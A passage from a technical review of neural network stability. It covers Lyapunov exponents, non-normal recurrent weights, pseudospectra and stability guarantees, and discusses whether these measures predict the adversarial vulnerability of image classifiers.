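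This temporary increase, called transient growth, makes the finite-time exponent change sign. The exponent is 0.37 over ten steps, −0.035 over 100 and −0.096 over 1,000, and it approaches a limit of −0.105.

The standard algorithm can miss the growth entirely. If $Q$ starts as the identity matrix, then $JQ = A$ has a zero below its diagonal, so $Q' = Q$ and $R = A$. The algorithm adds $\ln 0.9$ to both totals at every step and gives −0.105 from the start. It never uses the 10 above the diagonal, which causes all the growth. The method can therefore give a negative spectrum even when small gaps grow almost fortyfold along the way.

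Transient growth cannot happen in a stable system whose matrix is normal, meaning that the matrix commutes with its conjugate transpose. Embree and Carden (2012), in *Pseudospectra and Nonnormal Dynamical Systems*, explain why using eigenvectors. A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so a vector's components along them shrink independently and its length can only fall. The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix can be almost parallel, and then a short vector may be the difference of two very long ones. In one of their continuous-time examples, the starting vector (1, 1) is about 112 times one eigenvector minus 111 times another. The second component decays ten times as fast as the first, so the two stop cancelling, and by time 0.4 the vector's length has grown from 1.4 to 77.

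Sengupta and Friston call the spectral norm the "principal eigenvalue" and write that gradients grow exponentially when it exceeds 1. The spectral norm equals the largest absolute eigenvalue for a normal matrix, but it can be larger for other matrices. For example, the matrix $A$ has a spectral norm above 10, yet its powers decay.

To measure non-normality, Sengupta and Friston use a version of Henrici's number, $\|AA^* - A^*A\|/\|A^2\|$, where $A^*$ is the conjugate transpose. It is zero for normal matrices and about 5.5 for $A$. Dividing $A$ by 20 leaves the number at 5.5, but the new matrix has a spectral norm of 0.504, so each step shrinks every vector to about half its length or less. Non-normality makes transient growth possible but does not guarantee it. Embree and Carden consider single-number measures such as Henrici's departure from normality of little practical use.

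Transient growth also depends on the units. If the first coordinate of $A$ were measured in units 100 times as large, the 10 would become 0.1 and no vector would ever lengthen, but the eigenvalues would stay the same. Measurements of transient growth are therefore meaningful only in a norm that suits the task, such as one in which vectors of equal length have similar effects on the output.

In a nonlinear network the Jacobian changes from step to step, and then the eigenvalues of the individual matrices can mislead even about the long run. Let

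$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one repeatedly turns every vector into zero within two steps. Alternating them multiplies one coordinate by 4 every two steps, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of $\ln 2$. A spectral norm below some fixed number less than 1 at every step would rule out this growth, but a spectral radius below 1 does not.

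### How small a change to the matrix breaks stability

If training or rounding had left a small number $e$ in place of the zero in $A$, the eigenvalues would be $0.9 \pm \sqrt{10e}$. The larger eigenvalue is exactly 1 at $e = 0.001$, and any larger $e$ makes the system unstable. At $e = 0.004$ it is 1.1, so gaps eventually grow by 10% per step. The matrix $0.9I$, where $I$ is the identity, has the same eigenvalues as $A$, but no change with a spectral norm below 0.1 can destabilise it.

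The pseudospectrum describes this sensitivity. For a given $\varepsilon$, it contains every eigenvalue the matrix can have after a change of spectral norm at most $\varepsilon$. Equivalently, it contains every complex number $z$ for which $\|(zI - A)^{-1}\| \ge 1/\varepsilon$, where the norm counts as infinite if $z$ is an eigenvalue. The pseudospectrum of a normal matrix consists of discs of radius $\varepsilon$ around the eigenvalues, according to the University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction*. For $A$, it is a disc around 0.9 with a radius of about $\sqrt{10\varepsilon}$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 gives a radius of about 0.1, which is a hundred times $\varepsilon$.

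The distance to instability is the size of the smallest change to a matrix $A$ that brings an eigenvalue to absolute value 1. *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that this distance equals $1-\rho(A)$, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius, if $A$ is normal, and is much smaller than $1-\rho(A)$ if $A$ is highly non-normal.

The Kreiss matrix theorem connects the pseudospectrum to transient growth. Let $\rho_\varepsilon(A)$ be the largest absolute value in the pseudospectrum. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives two equal expressions for the Kreiss constant,

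$$\mathcal{K}(A) = \sup_{\varepsilon>0}\frac{\rho_\varepsilon(A)-1}{\varepsilon} = \sup_{|z|>1}\,(|z|-1)\,\|(zI-A)^{-1}\|,$$

and states the bounds for an $n$ by $n$ matrix:

$$\mathcal{K}(A) \;\le\; \sup_{k\ge0}\|A^k\| \;\le\; e\,n\,\mathcal{K}(A),$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The lower bound takes one line to prove. If no power of $A$ has a norm above $M$, then for $|z|>1$

$$\|(zI-A)^{-1}\| \le \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\|A^k\|}{|z|^{k+1}} \le \frac{M}{|z|-1},$$

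so $\mathcal{K}(A)$ cannot exceed $M$. The upper bound is much harder, and mathematicians reached the factor $en$ only in 1991.

For the example matrix, the first expression is largest near $\varepsilon = 0.004$, where it equals $(1.1-1)/0.004 = 25$. The theorem therefore places the peak between 25 and 136, and the true value is 38.7. For a recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units, the upper bound is about 2,700 times the lower one, so the lower bound is usually more informative.

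| | $A$ | $0.9I$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Spectral norm | 10.08 | 0.9 |
| Largest stretch after one or more steps | 38.7 | 0.9 |
| Kreiss constant | 25 | 1 |
| Distance to instability | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Long-run stability, short-run amplification and tolerance of weight changes are separate properties. $A$ and $0.9I$ have the same long-run decay rate but differ in the other two. The matrix $0.999I$ tolerates changes only up to 0.001, like $A$, but never amplifies any vector. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) amplifies some vectors tenfold at the first step, yet it tolerates changes up to about 0.1, like $0.9I$.

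### From a gap in the state to a changed decision

Amplification changes a decision only if it is large relative to the margin. Suppose the example system runs for ten steps and then outputs the sign of its first coordinate, with that coordinate and its negative as the two class scores. If the final value is 1, the margin is 2. Lowering the second coordinate of the starting state by 0.03 lowers the final value by $0.03 \times 38.7 \approx 1.16$ and flips the answer. If the final value were 100, the same change would not flip the answer. With $0.9I$ in place of $A$, a change of 0.03 in the starting state moves the final value by at most about 0.01.

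The second section's certificate makes this general for linear systems. If the scores are a function of the final state with Lipschitz constant $L$, no change to the starting state smaller than

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|A^k\|}$$

can alter the predicted class. For a nonlinear network, replacing $\|A^k\|$ with $\sigma_1(T_k)$ gives only an estimate for very small changes, because the Jacobians differ elsewhere.

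Long-run stability alone doesn't prevent a small perturbation from changing a decision. Suppose the decision is the sign of $x$. The map $x \to 0.9x$ shrinks the gap between any two trajectories, but it shrinks each trajectory's distance from the decision boundary at zero by the same factor. If the starting value moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the sign is therefore wrong at every later step.

A negative exponent also does not prevent repeated disturbances from accumulating. If every element of an input sequence shifts the state slightly, each step adds a new gap before the old ones have died out. A constant push of 0.001 per step on the second coordinate eventually moves the first coordinate of $A$'s system by 1, but the same push moves the state of $0.9I$ by only 0.01. These amplification factors, 1,000 and 10, are the reciprocals of the two systems' distances to instability. For any stable linear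 system, the largest amplification of a steady or oscillating push is the reciprocal of this distance, provided the distance is measured by allowing complex changes to the matrix.

Apart from that link, tolerance of weight changes doesn't determine whether an input perturbation can flip a decision, because the weights stay fixed.

### The other meaning: stability during training

"Dynamical stability" can also refer to how a network's weights behave during training. Here the state is the full set of weights, and each update is one step. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, trained a network with 83 weights and biases to classify iris flowers, and measured how far runs with slightly different initial weights drifted apart. They found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the learning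 rate. Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies a small deviation along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1-\eta c$, so the deviation dies out only if $c$ is positive and below $2/\eta$. Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, shows that momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, makes the update matrix non-normal. In a one-weight example with a spectral radius of 0.95, a single update can stretch a deviation by a factor of 5.1, although that figure depends on the units chosen for the momentum. Whether training settles down does not determine whether the resulting recurrent network's own state is stable or chaotic.

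## Are accurate recurrent networks stable?

A recurrent network can be highly accurate even if its recurrent weights alone would make small differences in its state grow. Sengupta and Friston found such weights in networks with accuracies of up to 99.94%. The networks themselves may still be stable, because the recurrent weights are only one part of each update. In the few trained language networks whose states researchers have followed on real text, differences in the starting state died out within about a hundred steps.

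### Accurate networks with unstable weight matrices

Sengupta and Friston trained three kinds of recurrent network. The simple kind passes its state through one matrix of recurrent weights and one nonlinear function at each step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has a memory cell $c_t$, which it updates together with the hidden state $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t).$$

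Here $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $z_t$ is the new content. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have entries between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much of the result reaches the hidden state. The network computes the three gates and $z_t$ from the previous hidden state and the current input, using a separate recurrent matrix for each, so an LSTM layer has four recurrent matrices. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with three.

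The networks learned to add two numbers, to classify 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative, and to recognise MNIST digits by reading one row of 28 pixels at a time. The last column of the table gives the range of Henrici's number, the measure of non-normality from the previous section, across each network's recurrent matrices.

| Task | Network | Test accuracy | Henrici's number |
|---|---|---|---|
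| Addition | LSTM | 99.87% | 1.3 to 5.0 |
| Addition | GRU | 99.94% | 1.6 to 4.8 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 83.81% | 1.2 to 3.8 |
| Film reviews | GRU | 85.96% | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| MNIST by rows | LSTM | training failed | – |
| MNIST by rows | GRU | 19.37–22.47% | 4.7 to 6.0 |

Sengupta and Friston's plots for networks trained on addition and film reviews show a few eigenvalues outside the unit disk, with absolute value above 1. The pseudospectra suggest that small changes to the weights could move more of them outside. Sengupta and Friston then repeated the training, dividing each recurrent matrix by an estimate of its largest stretching factor after every pass through the data. This brought the eigenvalues back inside the disk, but the pseudospectrum seemed to become more sensitive to small weight changes. They concluded that the networks had regained stability but lost robustness.

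The MNIST results don't show whether accurate networks are stable, because guessing would already give 10% accuracy. Sengupta and Friston mention that starting the recurrent weights from the identity matrix raises accuracy above 92%, but the networks they analysed started from random weights. Their argument that accuracy does not imply stability therefore depends on the other two tasks.

### One matrix is not the whole network

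The network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has a single hidden unit and no input, and its weight matrix has one eigenvalue, 2. Near zero, a small gap between two runs roughly doubles at each step, as the eigenvalue predicts. But a run that starts above zero settles at about 0.96, where the slope of $\tanh$ is 0.083, so each step multiplies a small gap by $2 \times 0.083 \approx 0.17$. The Lyapunov exponent there is about −1.8, so the network is strongly stable.

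The weights can also make a network look more stable than it is. An LSTM's memory cell keeps a fraction $f_t$ of its old content at each step, even if all four recurrent matrices are zero. With a forget gate of 0.98, a gap in the cell would then shrink by only 2% per step and take about 34 steps to halve, although the matrices' eigenvalues, all zero, would suggest that it vanishes in one step.

In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023) compared the spectral radius of trained weights with the networks' performance. The networks learned to play the video game Seaquest by imitating an expert. Some had low-rank recurrent matrices, and others had sparse ones, in which many weights stayed at zero. Both restrictions led to a low spectral radius after training, but when the game's conditions changed, the low-rank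 networks did well and the very sparse ones did not. Tumma and colleagues point out that the true Jacobian depends on the hidden state as well as the weights.

Henrici's number is problematic as evidence. A matrix can be spectrally unstable and still normal, contrary to what Sengupta and Friston write. Twice the identity matrix is an example, since all its eigenvalues are 2. Their numbers also need a baseline. For a large matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, Henrici's number is about 1.3 with the spectral norm and 1.4 with the root of the summed squares. The GRU for film reviews, with values from 0.8 to 1.8, is therefore about as non-normal as a random matrix. Most of the values for addition are well above that baseline, but without measurements from before training it is unclear how much of the non-normality training produced.

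### Does normalising the weights make them fragile?

Part of the apparent loss of robustness comes from the scale of the plots. Suppose we divide a matrix $W$ by a number $c > 1$. A complex number $z$ belongs to the $\varepsilon$-pseudospectrum of $W/c$ if $\|(zI - W/c)^{-1}\| \ge 1/\varepsilon$. Since

$$\left(zI - \tfrac{1}{c}W\right)^{-1} = c\,(czI - W)^{-1},$$

this condition is the same as $\|(czI - W)^{-1}\| \ge 1/(c\varepsilon)$, which means that $cz$ belongs to the $c\varepsilon$-pseudospectrum of $W$. Hence

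$$\sigma_\varepsilon(W/c) = \tfrac{1}{c}\,\sigma_{c\varepsilon}(W),$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon$ denotes the $\varepsilon$-pseudospectrum. If $c = 4$, a contour drawn at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ after the division is the old contour for $\varepsilon = 0.04$, shrunk by a factor of four. The same $\varepsilon$ now stands for a change four times as large relative to the weights, so the contour looks wider compared with the spread of the eigenvalues, even though the division has only rescaled the matrix.

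Rescaling can in fact make stability much harder to destroy. The previous section's matrix $A$, with 0.9 twice on the diagonal and 10 above it, becomes unstable after a change of just 0.001. Dividing it by its spectral norm, 10.08, raises that distance to about 0.54. The division also ends transient growth. If $\|M\| \le 1$, then

$$\|M^k\| \le \|M\|^k \le 1,$$

so no number of steps can lengthen any vector. Such a matrix can still be close to instability, like the previous section's $0.999I$.

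Sengupta and Friston's method does not guarantee a spectral norm of 1. It estimates the norm with one step of power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by $W^T$, rescales the result to length one, multiplies it by $W$ and measures the length. That length can never exceed the true norm, so the normalised matrix has a norm of at least 1. For a large random matrix with independent normal entries, the estimate is about 71% of the true norm, so the normalised matrix has a norm of about 1.41 and a spectral radius of about 0.71. Because the spectral radius is below 1, repeated application of the matrix eventually shrinks any vector, but a single application can still lengthen one by about 41%. Sengupta and Friston report that more iterations barely changed the contours, but with enough iterations the norm would approach 1 and transient growth under repeated application of the matrix would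 become impossible.

The scaling rule does not explain everything in Sengupta and Friston's plots, because they normalised during training and the later updates may have led to different weights. They also give no accuracies for the normalised networks. More importantly, a pseudospectrum describes how eigenvalues respond to changed weights. Sengupta and Friston altered no inputs and ran no adversarial attacks, so their experiments do not test their statement that a non-robust network is prone to such attacks.

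### Changing the weights and measuring accuracy

A more direct test changes the weights of a trained network and counts how many answers become wrong. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, did this with the image classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They sorted each network's weights by absolute value, split them into ten equal groups and changed one group at a time. As a control, they made the same change to a random tenth of the weights. The table gives the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

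| Change | ResNet-18, largest tenth | ResNet-18, random tenth | ResNet-50, largest tenth | ResNet-50, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.18 | 6.33 | 33.75 | 7.55 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.39 | 7.41 | 39.45 | 4.88 |
| Multiply by a factor | 74.38 | 5.08 | 66.63 | 3.35 |
| Divide by a factor | 79.33 | 3.33 | 71.94 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues describe the losses as percentage points, but that cannot be right for all of them. On Mini-ImageNet, a harder data set, they list a loss of 72.36 points for a network whose accuracy was about 40%. The figures are probably percentages of the original accuracy.

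As Chen and colleagues note, multiplying or dividing changes large weights by larger amounts, so the last two rows exaggerate the contrast. Adding or subtracting a constant changes every weight in a group equally, and doing this to the largest tenth still reduces accuracy roughly four to eight times as much as doing it to a random tenth. For each row, they chose the smallest change that measurably hurt the network when applied to the largest weights, so the losses in different rows do not come from changes of a common size. They also do not report variation between runs.

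The gap between the two groups resembles the gap between adversarial and random changes to an image. Picking the largest weights is crude, so more harmful changes of the same size probably exist. These classifiers are not recurrent, but the same procedure would work on an LSTM and would measure what Sengupta and Friston tried to infer from eigenvalues.

### Chaos without input, convergence with it

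The stability of a recurrent network's state can depend on whether the network receives input. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, trained an LSTM with 228 hidden units to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then set every input to zero and started two runs whose states differed by at most $10^{-7}$ in each entry. The runs stayed close at first, then separated and followed different, irregular paths, as chaotic systems do. When the same network was given real text, two runs that began far apart came together after about 70 steps.

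Not every trained network is chaotic without input. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, trained a simple network and an LSTM on the text of *Anna Karenina* and started each from about 15,000 different states or first words. Without input, every run settled at a single fixed point. When they fed each predicted word back in as the next input, every run ended in a repeating cycle. These cycles averaged 101 words for the simple network and 4,018 for the LSTM after 40 passes through the training data. They also reproduced the earlier examples of chaos using the original weights, and concluded that networks with random or well-trained weights are not chaotic in realistic use.

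That conclusion is too broad, since Laurent and von Brecht's chaotic LSTM was itself a trained network. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou also identified cycles from the predicted words and did not measure how fast nearby states separate. Small differences between states can grow for a long time before a run settles into a cycle. Feeding predicted words back as input can also hide these differences, because if two slightly different states lead to the same most likely word, both runs receive the same next input.

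Engelken and colleagues found that stronger fluctuating input steadily lowers the largest Lyapunov exponent of random networks, and they attribute this to two effects. Strong input pushes many units towards the flat ends of $\tanh$, where they barely respond to small differences. It also makes successive Jacobians less alike, so a direction stretched at one step is less likely to be stretched at the next. But *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) shows that even very strong input does not suppress the chaos if the share of units receiving it is below a critical value, which depends only on how strong the chaos is without input. In a standard LSTM the input weights connect to every unit, which may help explain why text stabilised Laurent and von Brecht's network.

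### Lyapunov exponents after training

On some tasks, the better networks are closer to instability. Vogt and colleagues trained LSTMs with 512 hidden units to predict the next character in *War and Peace*, using 60 random combinations of learning rate and dropout. The networks whose largest Lyapunov exponent was closest to zero had the lowest loss on held-out text. A likely reason is that a network stores information about earlier characters as differences in its state, and a strongly stable network erases those differences quickly. An exponent of −0.01 leaves 37% of a small difference after 100 steps, while an exponent of −0.1 leaves less than 0.01%. Vogt and colleagues offer this explanation but say it still needs verification.

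In a second experiment, Vogt and colleagues trained 256-unit LSTMs to predict people's movements in motion-capture recordings and varied the size of their starting weights. This time the mean of all the exponents correlated with the loss, and values closer to zero again went with better predictions. Both results are correlations, and the settings that changed the exponents may have affected the loss in other ways. The exponents also describe only the hidden state and leave out the memory cell, where differences may last longest.

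A network's Lyapunov spectrum alone does not determine its accuracy. On MNIST digits presented as sequences, *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) reports that several networks designed for stability have all their exponents near zero, while the exponents of an LSTM, a GRU and a simple recurrent network are well below zero. The GRU was still as accurate as the best of the networks designed for stability, but the LSTM and the simple network did badly.

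The training method can also affect stability, even when the task is the same. Engelken and colleagues used three algorithms to train networks of 500 units to produce an oscillation of varying frequency after an input pulse. One algorithm, full-FORCE, adjusts all the recurrent weights so that each unit follows the activity of a teacher network. It gave a more negative largest Lyapunov exponent than ordinary gradient training or FORCE, an older method that makes a much more restricted change to the weights.

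On some tasks, a network cannot have a negative largest exponent. When Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network to produce a steady sine wave without input, its largest exponent became zero. The exponent is zero because a run that is slightly ahead of another in the cycle stays ahead by the same amount. All other small differences between runs shrink to zero.

Engelken and colleagues also warn that a negative Lyapunov exponent shows only that tiny differences shrink, and they found that trained networks often have several stable patterns of activity. The one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has two stable states, at 0.96 and −0.96. A small push away from either state dies out quickly, but a push across zero moves the network to the other state, where it stays.

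### When transient growth is useful

Sengupta and Friston treat non-normal weights as a cause for concern. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, deliberately made them available to the network. Many earlier designs used orthogonal recurrent matrices, which prevent both growth and decay but limit what a network can compute. Kerg and colleagues instead wrote the recurrent matrix as

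$$V = P(\Lambda + T)P^T,$$

where $P$ is orthogonal, $\Lambda$ contains the eigenvalues and $T$ has entries only below the diagonal. A penalty kept the eigenvalues close to 1 in absolute value, while training could set $T$ freely. If $T = 0$, the matrix is normal, and any other $T$ makes it non-normal.

A chain of 100 units illustrates the effect of $T$. Each unit passes its value to the next, multiplied by 1.05, and nothing flows back, so all the eigenvalues are zero. A signal that enters the first unit grows to about 125 times its original size when it reaches the last unit 99 steps later, and then disappears completely. Until then, its position in the chain indicates when it arrived. Signals that arrive at different times occupy different units, which is useful for a network that must combine recent inputs.

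Whether training used $T$ depended on the task. To store ten symbols, wait 200 steps and repeat them, the network learned an almost exactly orthogonal matrix, with $T$ close to zero. To predict the next character in Penn Treebank, it learned a substantial $T$ and eigenvalues with an average size of 0.958. With 1,024 hidden units and training sequences of 300 characters, it achieved 1.49 bits per character, compared with 1.55 for the best orthogonal network (lower is better). An LSTM of the same size did better still, at about 1.37. These results suggest that non-normality can be useful, but Kerg and colleagues did not measure whether it also made the predictions more sensitive to altered inputs.

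### What guaranteed stability costs

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, tested how much accuracy recurrent networks lose when they are forced to be stable. They call a network stable if, for some fixed $\lambda < 1$, every step with the same input reduces the distance between any two states to at most $\lambda$ times its previous value. This is much stricter than requiring a negative Lyapunov exponent, because it applies to states that are far apart and to every possible input, and it rules out transient growth. For a simple $\tanh$ network, a recurrent weight matrix with spectral norm below 1 is enough. For LSTMs, they derived strict limits on the rows of the weight matrices, which guarantee that the distance shrinks over several steps combined.

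They first tuned unconstrained networks for the best performance, then retrained them with the same settings and the limits imposed. Higher scores are better for slot-filling, which means labelling the words of a travel request, and lower scores are better for the other tasks. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among.

| Task and measure | Simple, unconstrained | Simple, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
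|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot-filling, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words in Wikitext-2, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters in Penn Treebank, bits | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Requiring stability barely reduced the performance of the simple recurrent networks, but it reduced that of the LSTMs more on the language tasks. The stable LSTM lost about a third of the unconstrained LSTM's lead over simple networks on the word-level task and all of it on the character-level task.

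Miller and Hardt argue that the strict limits caused this loss, rather than stability itself. They ran the unconstrained language LSTMs on sequences from the data and used gradient ascent to search for pairs of states that would move as far apart as possible. Even the worst pairs they found moved closer together over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words, which agrees with the 70 steps in Laurent and von Brecht's experiment. But gradient ascent may miss the worst pair, just as an attack on an image classifier may miss an adversarial example, so the result is evidence of stability on the data but not proof. The result also allows the distance between states to grow for dozens of steps before it shrinks.

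Guaranteed stability limits memory in a way that Miller and Hardt make precise. Suppose a change in the input moves the next state by at most $L_x$ times the size of the change, and no input is larger than $B_x$. A network that sees only the last $k$ inputs then reaches almost the same state as one that sees the whole sequence, within a distance $\varepsilon$, as long as

$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\!\left(\frac{L_x B_x}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

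With $L_xB_x = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 66 inputs if $\lambda = 0.9$ and 917 if $\lambda = 0.99$. A task that depends on older inputs needs a $\lambda$ closer to 1. On short stretches of music, the networks that did best were unstable, with an estimated $\lambda$ of about 3.5. On longer sequences, the estimate fell to about 1.5 and their advantage disappeared.

A design that is merely free of chaos can keep nearly all of an LSTM's performance. Laurent and von Brecht built a network with the update

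$$h_t = \theta_t \circ \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \circ \tanh(Wx_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are gates between 0 and 1. Without input, the second term vanishes. Since $|\tanh(h)| \le |h|$ and the entries of $\theta_t$ stay below a fixed number less than 1, the state always decays to zero. With 5 million weights, this network had a perplexity of 106.3 on Penn Treebank, against 105.1 for an LSTM of the same size. On Text8, a larger collection, the figures were 142.0 and 139.9. The ability to behave chaotically is therefore not what makes LSTMs good at predicting words.

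Decay without input is a weaker guarantee than Miller and Hardt's. The gate $\theta_t$ depends on the previous state, so two runs on the same text could still differ. Control engineers often require incremental input-to-state stability, meaning that runs with the same input converge and runs with similar inputs stay close. De Carli et al. (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, study Laurent and von Brecht's design in terms of this property.

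State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, make the state update linear:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t .$$

In Mamba, a well-known example for language, $A_t$ is diagonal and all its entries lie between 0 and 1. If two runs of a layer start in different states but receive the same inputs, each step multiplies every entry of the difference between their states by a number below 1, so the difference shrinks without transient growth. The layer can still have a long memory, since an entry of 0.999 leaves half of a difference after 693 steps. The guarantee applies only to differences in the starting state, because $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input. Changing one word therefore alters both what enters the state and how quickly older content fades.

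## Do Lyapunov exponents show where a classifier is vulnerable?

Lyapunov exponents only partly show where a classifier is vulnerable. In narrow, deep networks, the largest finite-time exponent, which measures how strongly the network stretches small changes to an input, is often high near a decision boundary. But an input with a low exponent can still be easy to attack, and a high exponent doesn't make an input vulnerable if the top class's score is far enough above the others or if the output doesn't depend on the stretched directions.

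### Ridges along the boundary

Storm and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 36,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating the two classes. Every network reached a test accuracy of at least 98%. For each point, they computed the Lyapunov exponent between the input and the last hidden layer. High values formed a ridge along the circle, with low values on both sides. In deep networks, the direction of strongest stretching pointed straight across the ridge, towards the other class.

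Training creates the ridge because the output has to change from −1 to 1 between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the circle. If two such points are 0.02 apart, the network must stretch the gap by a factor of about 100, however many layers it has. The total stretch on the ridge therefore levels off as networks get deeper, while the exponent, which is the logarithm of the stretch divided by the number of layers, keeps falling. A stretch of 100 gives an exponent of 0.58 over eight layers and 0.29 over 16. Storm and colleagues also found that the stretch on the ridge was larger when the points were more densely packed, so the ridge's height partly reflects the spacing of the data.

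In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) found similar ridges in networks that transform their input continuously, and trained networks to suppress the ridges.

The ridge fades in wide networks, and the width at which it disappears grows roughly exponentially with depth. Storm and colleagues suggest that wide networks instead separate the classes by spreading the inputs out in a space with so many dimensions that a simple readout can divide them. As evidence, they left the hidden weights random, trained only the output weights, and found that the error fell as the network grew wider.

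Storm and colleagues propose that the fading of the ridge may explain why wider networks resist adversarial attacks better, but their measurements give little support for this. The ridge fades because stretching elsewhere rises to the same level, so a wide network stretches small input changes strongly everywhere. Storm and colleagues also do not report testing attacks on networks of different widths.

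### An attack from a 9 to a 4

On MNIST, Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each, which reached a test accuracy of 98.88%. To picture its 784-dimensional input space, they added a layer of two neurons just before the output and used the inputs to those two neurons as coordinates. The digits formed ten clusters, with exponents close to zero or negative at the centres and clearly positive around the edges.

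Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and their predictions were more uncertain. Storm and colleagues measured uncertainty by averaging the predicted probabilities of several networks trained from different starting weights and computing how evenly the average was spread over the classes. They report similar results for CIFAR-10. An accuracy of 98.88% means 112 errors in 10,000 images, and the exponent adds to this by helping to predict which images those are without using their labels. A small margin can also warn of errors, but Storm and colleagues do not test whether the exponent predicts them better than the margin does.

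They then attacked an image of a 9, changing it in small steps until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent was small at the start, rose as the image approached the decision boundary, and was low again once the image was well inside the region of 4s. The low exponent at the original image did not prevent the attack from succeeding, because the attack moved the image to a place where the network stretches changes more strongly. A successful adversarial example can also look as stable as an ordinary image, since its exponent can be just as low.

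The direction of strongest stretching correlated with the direction of the attack. The stretching direction may be more useful to an attacker than the size of the exponent, because it indicates which pixels to change.

### Kent's susceptibility ratio

Storm and colleagues computed exponents from Jacobians, which describe infinitely small changes. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of actual attacks. If $h(x)$ is the vector of class scores and $\delta$ is the change that the attack finds, the susceptibility ratio is

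$$\psi = \frac{|h(x+\delta) - h(x)|}{|\delta|}.$$

The bars stand for the root mean square of a vector's entries. The attack keeps $\delta$ at a fixed size and takes five gradient steps to move the scores as far as possible, whether or not the predicted class changes. To rate a whole network, Kent takes the geometric mean of $\psi$ over many images and attack sizes. For a given network, the ratio stayed fairly stable when the attack size varied by a factor of 1,000.

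In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 101 kinds of food, changes of size 0.0001 grew 747 times on their way to the output. Spread over 18 layers, this is an exponent of

$$\frac{\ln 747}{18} \approx 0.368,$$

or growth of about 44% per layer. The choice of norm contributes a large part of this figure. If the photographs had the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, the same growth measured in the $\ell_2$ norm would be only about 19 times, with an exponent of 0.16.

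The ratio for the whole network was 781 for ResNet-18, 791 for ResNet-34, 854 for ResNet-50, 893 for ResNet-101 and 847 for ResNet-152. ResNet-152's exponent per layer is only 0.044, about an eighth of ResNet-18's, even though its output is slightly more sensitive. The whole-network ratio is therefore a better measure for comparing networks of different depths.

Kent also built simpler convolutional networks of various depths and widths and measured them with random weights and after training. The table shows the results for networks with 32 channels per layer.

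| Layers | Random weights | Trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.749 | 579 | 772 times |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 | 1,440 times |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 | 769 times |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 | 152 times |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 | 29 times |
| 64 | 96.0 | 2,046 | 21 times |

Kent writes that the ratio rose by multiple orders of magnitude for every network, but it rose only about 20- to 50-fold for the deepest ones. The columns differ in input as well as training, because Kent tested the random networks on random noise and the trained ones on photographs. Part of the increase may also come from larger scores, which raise the ratio without changing any prediction.

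Width had no clear effect. At 16 layers, the trained networks' ratios ranged from 2,361 with 32 channels to 2,846 with 256. This doesn't fit well with the idea that wider networks are harder to attack, although Kent's widths may be too small to show the change that Storm and colleagues describe.

Networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate after an attack of size 0.01, with a correlation of −0.911. The test used only images that every trained network had classified correctly, so differences in test accuracy can't explain the correlation. But Kent trained all the networks the same way, which probably gave them scores of broadly similar size. Among the ResNets, whose ratios are close together, the relationship was weak. Kent left adversarially trained networks to future work, so it is unknown whether the ratio would identify them as more robust.

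### From a ratio to a radius

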